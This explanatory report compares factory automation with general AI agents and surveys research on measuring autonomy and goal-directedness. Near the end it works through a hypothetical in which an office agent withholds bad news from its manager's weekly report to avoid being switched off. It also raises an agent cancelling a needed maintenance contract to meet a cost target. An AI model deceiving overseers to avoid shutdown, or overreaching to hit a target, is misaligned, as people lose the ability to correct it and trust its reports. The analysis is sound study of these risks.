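# How confusing industrial automation with general AI agents distorts reasoning about AI risk

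## What industrial automation and general agents are, and the claim to be tested

Industrial automation means machines and control software that carry out a fixed, specified task in a prepared setting, such as a welding robot on a car line or a controller that keeps an oven at its set temperature. A general agent is an AI system that can pursue many kinds of goals across many settings, choosing its own steps with little supervision. People use many of the same words for both ("robot", "AI", "automation"), and they have had far longer to form opinions about factory machines. In 2024, 4,664,000 industrial robots were at work worldwide (Robotics & Automation News, 2025). People may judge the risk of an AI agent by what they know of these machines, or interpret a factory accident through their fears about AI. Whether they do either, and whether it misleads them, is an empirical question.

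### One factory, two systems

In a factory that ships its goods in cardboard boxes, a robot arm at the end of the line stacks the boxes on pallets inside a fenced cell. Engineers have programmed it with the size of the boxes, the pick-up point on the conveyor, the stacking pattern and a speed limit. Its control software determines little beyond how much current to send to each motor and perhaps which free place on the pallet to fill next. Opening the gate in the fence or pressing the red emergency button cuts the power to the motors. If a box arrives crushed, the arm cannot order better ones. It drops the box or halts with a fault code, and a person walks over.

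In the office upstairs, the manager has told an AI agent to cut the factory's running costs by a tenth this year. The agent has accounts for email, purchasing and the code that schedules production. Nobody has written down the steps, so it has to decide what counts as a running cost, which suppliers to write to, whether to cancel a maintenance contract, and whether to rewrite the scheduling code so that the night shift needs fewer people. If one supplier refuses a discount, it can look for another. Its permissions limit what it can do. It has a spending cap, a person must sign every contract, and an administrator can close its accounts. These limits work if somebody thought of them beforehand or notices trouble in time. Closing the accounts does not recall an email or undo an order. Whether a capable agent would have reasons to avoid being switched off is a separate argument.

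The office agent is invented, but engineers are trying to build systems like it. Zhang (2026), in *Agent Manufacturing*, gives the example of a contract manufacturer of medical device housings. A software agent monitors measurements of parts as they come off the press and detects a critical dimension drifting. A conventional system would sound an alarm at a preset limit. Zhang's agent compares the drift with earlier ones on the same material, infers that the mould temperature may be the cause because a technician serviced the chiller the week before, and sends a maintenance agent a request to check it. Zhang acknowledges that no factory yet runs this way from end to end. A 2026 survey by Henkel and colleagues, which Zhang cites, placed 75% of the reported industrial systems between laboratory validation and demonstration in a realistic setting, and found deployment-oriented evidence for only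 9.1%.

### Three properties

Autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction or approval. Generality is the range of tasks and settings in which it performs well. Goal-directedness is how far the pursuit of an outcome, by new means if the old ones fail, explains its behaviour. A rough test for goal-directedness is to block the system's usual method and see whether it tries another. When the conveyor jams, the arm waits, but when the office agent's cheapest supplier becomes unavailable, the agent looks for the next cheapest.

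Factory machines have some of these properties too, by engineers' own definitions. ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines a robot as a mechanism with "a degree of autonomy", and autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks from sensing and the current state, "without human intervention". It defines an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". So an engineer can correctly call the box-stacking arm autonomous and multipurpose. In one sense the arm is more autonomous than an office agent that must ask before every purchase, because it can run all night with nobody nearby. But a person has already spelled out the arm's "intended" task. The arm is multipurpose because a person can reprogram it to weld, though it cannot switch to welding on its own when the boxes run out.

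The properties also vary separately. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives each one a graded scale, using "goal complexity" roughly in place of goal-directedness. It rates a Waymo driverless car above the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools on autonomy, but below it on generality. Someone who says "AI is becoming more autonomous" could therefore mean either kind of system.

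### The controller loop and the agent loop

Most industrial automation rests on feedback control, which has three steps: measure, compare with a set point, correct. Suppose a mould should stay at 60 °C. A sensor reads 57 °C, so the error is 3 degrees. The simplest controller multiplies the error by a fixed number that an engineer has chosen, say 10% of heater power per degree, and turns the heater to 30%. When the reading climbs to 59 °C the heater drops to 10%. In symbols,

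u = K × (r − y),

where r is the set point, y the measurement, K the engineer's fixed number and u the correction. Practical controllers usually add terms for how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing, and they repeat the cycle many times a second. Nothing in the loop represents why anyone wants the mould at 60 °C. If the sensor comes loose and hangs in cold air, the controller will heat the mould until something else stops it.

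A Unitree H1 humanoid robot failed in this way in a Chinese factory in 2025. Engineers had tethered it by the head for safety, but its balance software didn't account for the tether. According to Fox News' *'CyberGuy': Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic*, the software registered the tether's pull as a continuous fall. It kept correcting, which made the robot flail its arms and legs.

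A language-model agent runs a different loop. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into an agent by adding ordinary software that supplies a goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model uses this information to produce a plan, then a request to use a tool, such as "search the invoices for packaging". The software carries out the request and adds the result to the record, which the model uses to produce the next request. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished, the agent reaches a step limit, or a step needs a person's approval.

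The mould controller and the office agent both act, check the result and act again, so a sceptic could, with some justification, call the agent a controller with a very elaborate correction rule. They differ in what can change from one cycle to the next. The controller can change only the heater power, while the agent can send an email, cancel an order or write new code, even if nobody listed that action in advance.

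Zhang makes the same distinction within factory software. In older "multi-agent" scheduling systems, programs representing individual machines bid for jobs, but the designer had fixed the messages, the bidding rules and the objective. Zhang calls this thin autonomy, and uses "thick autonomy" for systems whose own reasoning can extend or change the rules while they run. Adding a language model as a machine's interface is not enough for thick autonomy. Factory software that accepts requests in plain English and maps them onto a fixed menu of coded actions does not meet Zhang's definition of an agent-run factory.

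### The claim in three parts

The claim that people confuse the two kinds of system, and so misjudge AI risk, contains three statements, any of which could be false while the others are true.

One claim is that people apply their beliefs about one kind of system to the other. Using the same word for both does not show this, because a person may call both "robots" and still expect quite different things from each. Better evidence would be someone reasoning aloud from factory machines to AI agents, or survey answers about one that correlate with experience of the other.

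The next part of the claim is that the two kinds of system differ in the properties on which those beliefs depend. "It stays in its cell" is a sound belief about the arm because of the fence and the fixed program. Where the systems are alike, applying a belief about one to the other is good inference. For instance, both can go wrong on a bad input, so a person who learned that from a loose temperature sensor has learned something true of agents. People who defend past automation as the right reference class for AI (the group of past cases from which to estimate how a new case will turn out) dispute the difference but may readily accept the transfer of beliefs. Zhang disagrees with them about safety, arguing that the older factory systems became safe largely because designers bounded what the software could do, and that "that solution does not transfer" to thick autonomy. This argument is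 based on how the systems work and is not supported by accident figures. The distinction it relies on is also getting harder to draw. Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026* lists agentic AI among the technologies now entering robots, and Zhang expects agents to run on top of conventional control equipment rather than replace it.

The last statement is that the transfer changes people's judgements of risk. Somebody may liken an AI agent to a welding robot and still rate its danger as they would have anyway, because the rating comes from their politics or their trust in technology companies. The effect is a distortion only if it moves judgements away from the truth. Factory robots have accident records, but nobody knows the true long-run risk from general agents, so evidence that judgements shift will be easier to find than evidence that they shift in the wrong direction.

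### Two directions of error

If the transfer does mislead people, it can do so by comforting or frightening them. The comforting belief is that an AI system is a machine, so people can just switch it off. This is close to right for the box-stacking arm, because cutting the power stops its motion and it can only do harm within its reach. Switching off the office agent would not undo the emails it had already sent or the contracts it had already cancelled, and someone would have to notice in time that it needed switching off. The belief concerns perceived controllability, which is how far people think humans can control a system.

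The opposite error is misplaced fear, which often involves anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits such as intentions or anger to nonhuman things. In 2015 a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Germany killed a 22-year-old contractor. Global News reported that he was helping to set up the stationary machine when it grabbed him and crushed him against a metal plate. The robot apparently had no technical defect, according to TimesLIVE's *Robot kills worker in VW plant, tweet goes viral over Terminator connection* (2015). When *Financial Times* journalist Sarah O'Connor tweeted the news, she received a flood of jokes about Sarah Connor, the film heroine who fights a murderous AI called Skynet, according to IBTimes UK's *Terminator?*. O'Connor was uncomfortable with the jokes and reminded people that somebody had died. The jokes show how readily people associate a factory death with the story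 of a machine rebellion, but they are poor evidence that anyone believed it.

The rebellion story, if taken seriously, would hide the causes that matter. In 2023, a robot arm in South Korea that was lifting boxes of peppers onto pallets picked up a worker inspecting its sensors and crushed him to death against the conveyor. The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* attributed this to the robot's failure to tell a man from a box. The machine's behaviour had even less to do with a death in September 2026, also during pallet loading in South Korea. 설 (2026) reported in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* that staff had successfully switched off the equipment to fix a fault and told everyone to leave. They then restarted it without seeing that one man was still inside, straightening goods on a pallet. He died four days later.

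Humanoid robots are described as attacking people even when nobody is hurt. heise online's *Malfunction* reported that some commentators on the H1 video saw the machine as alive and aggressive, though the likely cause of its behavior was an error in its code. An AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) stated that the robot "unexpectedly attacked an engineer", then attributed the incident to a fault in its automatic correction. Sometimes there was no accident at all. *Are we seeing a machine uprising?* (O'Rourke, 2023) traced a viral clip of a box-moving robot attacking a factory worker to a team of animators.

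Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see a similar pair of dangers for regulators. Rules that apply identical standards to very different agents risk "either unnecessary barriers or dangerous oversight gaps". They argue for this warning about rules but do not test it, and it does not show how often people make either mistake.

### How an experiment can test it

In September 2026 a humanoid robot in China kicked a remote control out of an engineer's hand. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) described an apparent malfunction in a machine built to mimic human movement. *KI-Roboter kickt Fernsteuerung aus Hand von Entwickler* (2026), in the Austrian newspaper Heute, reported that the robot had "attacked" one of its developers and that the event was intensifying the debate on AI risk. Comparing how afraid the two articles left their readers would reveal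 little about the effect of the wording, because the audiences differ in so many other ways.

A framing experiment avoids this problem by randomly giving people from one pool different words or descriptions for the same thing and comparing their answers. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average in age, politics and prior fear of robots, so a gap larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. The material is often a vignette, a short invented description that participants read before answering questions. In a vignette about the office agent, half the participants could read that the factory has installed "an automated cost-control system" and half that it has installed "an AI agent", with every other sentence identical. All would then rate the danger from 1 to 7.

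Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, most commonly Cohen's d. This is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. If the "agent" group averages 4.6, the "system" group 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d = 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. At d = 0.4, a person picked at random from the "agent" group has about a 61% chance of giving a higher rating than one picked from the "system" group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Effect size differs from statistical significance, which concerns whether chance alone could easily have produced the gap. Significance depends partly on sample size, so even a trivial difference can be significant in a survey of many thousands, while a small one will usually not reach significance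 in a study with forty people in each group.

Interpreting such a gap requires knowing what the researchers varied. If the "agent" vignette also mentions that the system can spend money unsupervised, higher ratings may be a sensible response to a more dangerous machine. Changing only the name isolates the effect of the word, but readers may still reasonably take "agent" as a hint about abilities that the vignette leaves out.

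## Which properties differ: autonomy, generality and goal-directedness

Whether readers are right to take the word "agent" as a hint depends on which abilities set agents apart from factory machines. Computer scientists don't agree on a list of these abilities. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions of an AI agent from 1995 to 2024 and drew four properties from them: autonomy, generality, goal complexity and efficacy (a system's ability to perceive and change its environment). They grade each property from 0 to 5.

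### Four scales and four machines

| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as its user dictates | Observes but changes nothing | No goal | Performs no task |
| 1 | Automates one task; a person directly oversees the rest | Small effects in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks; a person must stay ready to take over | Small effects through people, or substantial ones in a simulation | One goal, through a more complex sequence of actions | A family of related tasks, such as board games |
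| 3 | Does most tasks alone; needs a person's input for critical decisions | Small physical effects, substantial effects through people, or near-full control of a simulation | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them directly | Several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Substantial physical effects, or near-full control through people | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Most domains of human thinking |
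| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Near-full control of a physical environment | Also generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | All domains of human thinking |

A system's efficacy level depends on how much it can change and whether it acts in a simulation, through people who act on its output, or directly on the physical world. A system with a little direct power over physical objects therefore has the same level as one with considerable power exercised through people.

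Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems: AlphaGo (a program that plays the board game Go), the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and a Waymo driverless taxi. They rated no factory machines, and their paper predates the agents of 2026. In the next table, only the taxi's levels are theirs. The levels for a mould-temperature controller, a welding robot and the cost-cutting office agent are this report's own judgments, based on their level descriptions, and a reader could reasonably move several of them by a level.

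| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Origin of the levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature controller | 1 or 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Inferred from the level descriptions |
| Welding robot | 1 or 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Inferred from the level descriptions |
| Driverless taxi (Waymo) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
| General agent of 2026 (the office agent) | 3 | 3 or 4 | 4 | 3 or 4 | Inferred from the level descriptions |

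The agent's row starts from the levels Claude 3.5 Sonnet received in 2025, which were 4 for goal complexity and 3 for everything else. The office agent still needs a person's signature on every contract, which keeps its autonomy at 3. It has to interpret a vague instruction to cut running costs by a tenth, which takes it part of the way to level 5 on goal complexity, but a person set the goal. The welding robot gets a 2 because a car body needs a long series of welds. An engineer planned that series in advance, so someone who credits only sequences a machine finds itself would give the robot a 1.

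Efficacy is a poor way to tell the classes apart. The controller heats a real mould, so it rates as high on efficacy as Claude with tools. The classes differ much more clearly in goal complexity and generality, though a system can have one without the other. The taxi has to balance safety, speed, traffic rules and passenger comfort, so it matches the agent on goal complexity, but its generality is low because it only drives.

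### Running unattended and choosing what to do

The two factory machines have two autonomy levels each because the rating depends on what counts as "all tasks". If the job is to run the moulding press, the controller automates one task among many and is at level 1. If the job is to keep the mould at 60 °C, the controller does all of it alone in the conditions its engineers planned for, and may run for years without anyone looking at it. That puts it at level 4, the same as the taxi and above the office agent.

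The controller can do this, and the box-stacking arm can run all night, because somebody specified each machine's whole task beforehand. People often interrupt the office agent, by contrast, but let it choose its own steps.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of AI systems that act on their own initiative, classes a thermostat as a "delegated system" rather than a delegated agent because it only compares the temperature with its set point. The thermostat's design also determines in advance whether and when it acts, while an agent, according to the theory, must decide both. The office agent constantly makes these decisions. If a supplier does not reply, for example, it must decide whether to send a second email, and whether to send it today or on Thursday.

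The controller's only output is heater power between 0 and 100%, so an engineer can work out the worst it will do unattended and fit a separate cut-out for that case. Nobody can do the same for the office agent, because the actions its permissions allow can combine in more ways than anyone will check. Long unattended service is therefore good evidence of how a machine with a fixed set of outputs will behave, but much weaker evidence for one that composes new actions.

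The word "autonomous" causes trouble for researchers as well as lay people. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) searched for academic work on rules for AI agents. They found about 995 papers on AI governance but had to discard 552 because these dealt with "autonomous" devices such as vehicles and drones and did not address agentic systems. Singapore's 2026 governance framework, which they quote, instead defines agentic AI as systems that "can plan across multiple steps to achieve specified objectives".

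### Measuring goal-directedness by prediction

Goal complexity measures how difficult the goals a system can handle are, not how strongly the system pursues them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) addresses the strength of pursuit, using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that attributing a goal to a system is justified when doing so helps predict what the system does. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

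The calculation needs a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how well it serves the proposed goal. For every level of success that is possible, the researchers find the most random way of behaving that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) Taking the most random behaviour avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does at the goal. They then take whichever of these reference policies best predicts the system's real choices, and subtract the score of a blind guess:

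MEG = max over p of E[ Σ ( log p(d) − log(1/n) ) ]

p(d) is the probability that a reference policy gives to the system's actual choice d, given what the system could observe, and n is the number of options the system had. Σ sums over the system's decisions, and E averages over its behaviour. The logarithms are natural.

The paper's running example is a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right, at even odds. The mouse can see which, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The reference policies for this choice have the form

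p(towards) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β is 0 for a mouse that moves at random and grows without limit as the mouse approaches perfection. The policy that best predicts this mouse has β = log 2, which gives 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, while a coin toss gets log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, and one that wanders at random scores 0.

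A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the utility function predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the score negative for worse-than-random performance would separate the two. They interpret the score as an amount of evidence. In one experiment, they enlarged the target area in a small simulated grid in steps, and the score of an optimal policy towards that target fell. The larger target was easier to reach by chance, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the policy aimed at it.

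### Measuring how much of its ability a system uses

A low MEG score can mean that a system does not pursue the goal or that it is bad at reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by comparing what a system achieves with what its own abilities would allow:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the system's average performance, R₀ is the performance of random behaviour, and R* is the performance the system would reach if it fully used its capabilities. Suppose random behaviour earns 2 points, the system's capabilities would allow 10, and it earns 8. Then GD = (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.75. A weaker system that earns 5 points, the most its capabilities allow, has a GD of 1.

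R* is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a system could have done. Everitt and colleagues estimated it from smaller tasks in a simulated world of blocks. In one experiment, a model was given three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. The researchers first had the model estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size but always stacks the two blocks with the highest estimates. The average height of that builder's towers was their estimate of R*. Three other tasks required the model to work out how to split blocks into two towers of similar height, to carry out the plan despite random disruptions, and to do everything together.

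The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google DeepMind, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, close to the full score of 1, though they seemed to fall slightly short on the tower task and the combined task. Most of the others fell clearly short on at least one task, and the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four.

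The models usually fell short in measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once and built a poor tower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer did not matter made it do worse.

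The method assumes that a model uses its ability more fully on a small task than on a large one. If it underuses its ability on both, R* is too low and the score is too high. The score also measures only how the model pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short, so an apparent lack of effort could be the pursuit of another goal.

Those models are now well behind the best available. Two studies from 2026 look inside a single model instead of ranking many. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through mazes to a goal square, one move at a time. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on 7-by-7 grids to 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. The researchers also trained a small classifier to reconstruct, from the model's internal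 activity, where the model represented itself, the walls and the goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on this reconstructed map. Much of what looked like weak pursuit of the goal may therefore have come from a poor map. However, the researchers could not reliably change the model's moves by altering its internal activity, so it is still unclear whether the map caused those moves.

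The same model always fetched a key when a locked door blocked its way. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that training on text about games, where keys usually mean progress, had left an association that the prompt did not override. A temperature controller has no such associations, because it was designed only for its one task. The other study, on how a coding model represents its next step, is relevant to whether goals are real properties of a system.

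### A perfect score for a thermostat

A temperature controller does extremely well on both measures. The simplest kind checks the temperature once a minute and switches the heater on below the set point and off above it. If only one of the two settings is best at each reading, the controller always selects it and scores 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a uniquely optimal policy always gets the maximum score. MEG adds up the scores for each decision, so a day of 1,440 decisions totals about 998.

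The ratio that Everitt and colleagues devised leads to a similar conclusion. They designed it for language models, which can leave a skill unused. A controller always performs as well as its capabilities allow, so R equals R* and it scores 1, higher than most of the models they tested. Strong pursuit of a given goal therefore cannot be what separates general agents from industrial automation, since industrial machines show more of it on a narrow enough task.

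The controller has a narrow range of goals and means. An operator can set it to 60 °C or 80 °C, but its possible goals differ only in temperature, and its means of reaching them are just as limited. The office agent accepts any goal that someone can put into a sentence, and has far more ways to pursue it. The range of goals is close to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call generality, but the range of means is a separate property. AlphaGo, for example, has one goal and a vast number of ways to reach it, all of which consist of placing stones on a board. The taxi accepts many destinations and can reach them by many routes, but only by driving.

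Systems also differ in how they choose among the means they have. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) uses a classification from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook in which a thermostat only reacts, while a robot taxi compares routes using a model of its environment before picking one. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also lists a thermostat as reactive, with no model of its own because the relevant physics is implicit in its design.

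Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turn this into a test in *Discovering Agents*. They count a system as an agent if it would change its behaviour when its actions began to affect the world differently. Suppose somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room. A person who noticed would switch it off, but the thermostat does not adapt. It switches the heater on because the room is cold, and keeps it on as the room gets colder.

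But if the thermostat's designers had known about the altered heater, they would have designed the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. They conclude the same about most AI systems that learn by trial and error, because the training process adapts to a changed world and the finished program generally does not.

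Language-model agents are harder to classify. The model inside the office agent may stay the same after training, but the text it works from changes with every step. Kenton and colleagues observe that it is easy to tell a human in ordinary language that the consequences of an action have changed. The office agent can also use such a message, whereas the thermostat cannot use messages at all. If the agent's record shows that the "cancel" button on a supplier's website now confirms orders, the agent can cancel by email instead. How reliably a particular agent does so is an empirical question.

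These differences affect which lessons from factory machines apply to agents. The expectation that a machine left alone will keep doing the same sort of thing it did yesterday holds for systems with a narrow range of goals and means, which agents do not have. But both narrow machines and agents can meet a target while defeating the purpose behind it. A controller with a loose sensor overheats the mould, and an agent that has to cut costs may cancel the maintenance contract that keeps the factory running.

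### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

All of this assumes that goal-directedness is a property of systems. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no one can measure it objectively. In their view, a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits the system, and different models can fit equally well.

Part of Rajcic and Søgaard's argument concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour so far may fit all three. They also change the example in ways that make the measure give odd results. If the maze has no cheese, every path is equally good, so random wandering looks the same as an optimal search. MacDermott and colleagues' measure addresses that case by giving a score of zero whenever the system cannot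 affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so it cannot show that the mouse lacks the goal. Adding a second mouse creates a more serious problem, because when each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out.

They argue that looking inside the system does not help, because very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

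Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends largely on how the observer describes it. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) calculate the probability that a system is an agent by comparing how well device and agent descriptions predict its behaviour. A thermostat fits both the device description "if temperature is below the command, start heating" and the agent description "make sure the temperature is close to the command". The two are about equally simple, so if they also predict the thermostat's behaviour equally well, the probability that it is an agent is one half.

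Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, similarly argues that whether a physical system behaves in a goal-directed way depends on what the observer defines as the agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) lists four choices an observer has to make before calling anything an agent: where the system ends and its environment begins, which variables count as causes, what qualifies as pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. MacDermott and colleagues concede that their score depends heavily on which variables the researcher measures. Any system that behaves predictably can get the maximum score if it is measured relative to its own actions.

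The best reply is that somebody does have to make these choices, but they don't make the answer arbitrary. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but everyone who measures it from the road gets the same number. If observers draw the boundary at the thermostat's casing and someone reverses the heater, they will all see the room get colder. If someone blocks the office agent's cheapest supplier, they can all see whether the agent writes to another. For judging risk, the results of such interventions matter more than whether "goal" is the right word for what produces them. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) adds that circumstances may prevent a system from doing what it otherwise could, so watching its ordinary behaviour without intervening can miss the difference.

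Evidence from inside a coding model gives the reply some support. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B lists of two to four programming steps, such as checking whether a list of words contains a palindrome. They found 122 small components whose combined output represented the next step before the model began to write it. A description decoded from that output three tokens (short pieces of text) before the step began matched what the model went on to do more than 90% of the time. The researchers then copied the components' output from a Python program into an unrelated C++ program. In 96% of cases the model started to carry out the copied step there, in correct C++ and so with a different sequence of symbols.

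If an internal state brings about the same operation by different means, calling it a goal is more than a convenient description. The experiment also suggests why Rajcic and Søgaard's classifiers found nothing. Rajcic and Søgaard examined the fixed weights of very small networks, whereas Sen Sharma and colleagues examined and changed a large model's activity while it worked. The evidence is still limited. The prompt spelled out every step, so a person had supplied the subgoals, and the researchers chose the criteria for calling them goals. They also report that models of this size do not robustly keep to a goal when something unexpected gets in the way. A reversed heater or a lost supplier would test that part of goal-directedness.

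The evidence for that part has to come from behaviour. In one test by Everitt and colleagues, a model had to build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed once it reached a certain height, and the model could then start again or give up. The models that rebuilt most were largely those with high scores on the main tasks, though the Gemini models did not follow this pattern. Rajcic and Søgaard would go further and observe how systems act in realistic simulations, without first deciding what their goals are. They accept the existing measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their modelling assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions hold.

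## Arguments that reason from past automation to general agents

People who expect AI agents to be safe often point to the good record of older machines. Their reasoning usually has this form:

1. Past automation was safe in some respect because of a certain feature.
2. General agents resemble past automation.
3. So general agents will be safe in that respect too.

A machine's safety record is a reason to think an agent safe only if the agent shares the particular feature that made the machine safe. For example, a current limiter on the box-stacking arm caps the force it can apply whatever its program does, because the limiter is a separate device that the program cannot change. The office agent's spending cap works in the same way if the bank enforces it and the agent cannot alter the setting, so in that case the success of limiters is a good reason to trust the cap. The arm has also never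 hurt anyone in the next building, but that is because it is bolted to the floor. An agent with an email account is not confined to one place, so this part of the arm's record is no reason to think the agent safe, though that difference alone does not show that the agent is dangerous.

The same test applies to arguments that general agents are dangerous. Factory robots have crushed people because a heavy arm moves through a space where somebody may be standing. An agent that handles invoices has no arm, so deaths caused by factory robots are not evidence that it will kill anyone.

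### Switching it off

The mathematician Norbert Wiener was already arguing in 1960 against the most familiar reassurance, that people can always turn a machine off. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he described a public that believed humans could interfere with a machine at any time because humans had made it. Wiener thought people had formed this belief around machines that supplied only power, and that it did not carry over to machines that also did some of the thinking.

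An off switch prevents harm only if stopping the machine stops the harm, somebody knows in time that it needs stopping, and the machine cannot interfere with the switch. Wiener focused on the second condition. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because the nerves do not carry signals about where the limbs are. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner can stop the machinery on any day but may go bankrupt from a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

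The worry that a machine might interfere with its off switch is newer. The arm's program contains no representation of the red button and no action that could affect it. An agent may have both, so instrumental convergence could apply to it. This is the prediction that systems with very different goals will seek the same means, such as staying switched on or gaining resources. Suppose the office agent has a 90% chance of reaching its savings target if nobody intervenes, and a 30% chance that the manager will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. If it first left bad news out of the weekly report, so that the manager saw no reason to intervene, it could raise this to nearly 90%. An agent that ranked plans only by their chance of success would hide the news, even if it placed no value on its own survival.

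The calculation assumes that the agent can foresee the manager's reaction, has some influence over it, and has nothing in its training or instructions that counts against deceiving people. Developers work to make the last assumption false. Their success has to be judged by how real agents behave, not by how reliably the arm's red button works.

### Wiener and Samuel on whose purposes machines pursue

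Wiener's main evidence that machines could outrun their makers was a program that played checkers. Arthur Samuel had written it at IBM. The simplest kind of game program scores each possible move by a fixed formula,

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where each f measures some factor in the resulting position, such as pieces gained or freedom of movement, and each w is a weight that the programmer has chosen. A learning program stops from time to time, goes over the record of past games, and works out which weights best separate the games it won from those it lost. It then plays on with the new weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this the machine could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer had still chosen the list of factors, but could no longer predict the weights or the tactics.

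Wiener concluded that if people use a machine too fast for them to interfere with, they must make sure beforehand that the goal they have given it is what they truly want, not just something that looks like it. For instance, a machine that learned strategy from a war game might win on points but sacrifice the nation's survival if the game's rules for victory did not match what the country wanted.

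Samuel replied in the same journal four months later. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that it has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, it puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer also specified. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

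Samuel knew where the checkers program's abilities had come from, and he had a good answer to the idea that machines will develop ambitions of their own. But he did not answer Wiener's warning that machines may pursue people's purposes in ways those people would have forbidden. That warning does not require a machine with a will. The bottle factory has none, and its owner got the maximum productivity he asked for. The "subsidiary intentions" can cause trouble because a person who specifies a purpose may not foresee everything that follows from it.

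Samuel's premise is also harder to apply to language models. Programmers write the procedure that trains a model, but not the rules that the trained model follows. The model that Arghal and colleagues put in mazes sometimes collected useless keys, though nobody had instructed it to. Samuel's defenders could reply that the habit came from text that people had written, so people had put it in. The principle would then hold, but it would no longer be reassuring, because people cannot control what they do not know they have put in. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* defends a stricter version, in which a computer does only what people know how to order it to do. That describes a welding program well, but developers train models largely for tasks that nobody knows how to write out as orders.

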